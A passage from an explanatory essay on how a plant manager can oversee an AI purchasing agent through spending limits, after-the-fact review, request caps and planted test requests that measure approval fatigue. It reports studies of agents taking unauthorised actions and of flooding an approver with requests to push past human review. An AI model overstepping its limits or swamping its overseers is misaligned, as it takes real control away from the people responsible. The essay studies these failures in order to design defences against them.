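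However, a hard limit would block a $6,200 purchase whether it was good or bad. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) concludes that narrow checks suit duties that software can verify from a short record, such as staying within a budget, while broader review is easier to justify for matters of judgment. It suggests combining the two but doesn't test this. In the plant, the software would enforce the $5,000 limit, and the manager would decide whether this gearbox deserves an exception.

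Reviewing purchases afterwards is often better when the plant can reverse them. If Hale Drives gave a full refund within 30 days, the manager could let the agent spend up to $7,000 on returnable parts and review the purchases every Friday. A request would then take more attention than it saved, by the earlier test for asking or delegating. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners also care whether they can undo an action and work out later what happened.

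The weekly review should also cover purchases that turned out well. More than a third of the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues recorded came in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. A manager who investigates only complaints would miss these, and might not notice the agent's habit until an overstep was expensive. Later review also can't recover money spent on a custom part that can't be returned.

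### Too many requests

The most serious objection is that frequent requests train people to approve them, and the decline in refusals during Anthropic's experiment is good evidence for it.

Writing a military request takes several people's time, which limits how many a headquarters receives. An agent can write one in seconds. If a company has 40 agents that each send ten requests a day, and a manager needs five minutes to consider each one properly, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours a day. In practice the manager will approve most of them unread. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the limit on how many workers one supervisor can manage, and say designers need to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error.

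A company can cap the number of pending requests, merge duplicates, and lock out an agent that keeps asking after a refusal. Kodathala and colleagues built such limits into their system, but flooding the approver still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of their trials with a simulated human, so these limits alone are not enough. A cap can also block an important request, so an agent that has reached it needs a way to mark a request as urgent without marking all of them.

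Making more of the rules clear would be a better way to reduce requests than training agents to ask less, since the evidence is that agents already ask too seldom when the rules are unclear. *Toward a Science of Intent* observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action. If the manager has approved 30 requests in a row for urgent parts between $5,000 and $7,000, the plant should consider a rule that covers such purchases. Before adopting it, someone should check how those 30 purchases turned out, because a manager too tired to review the requests carefully would also have approved them all.

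The plant could measure the manager's attention by including an occasional request that nobody should approve, such as a gearbox for a line the plant has already scrapped. The manager would have to agree to this beforehand, and the payment software would have to block the test orders. If the manager approves half of the test requests, the manager's approvals are a weak safeguard, and the plant can cut the total number of requests and test again.
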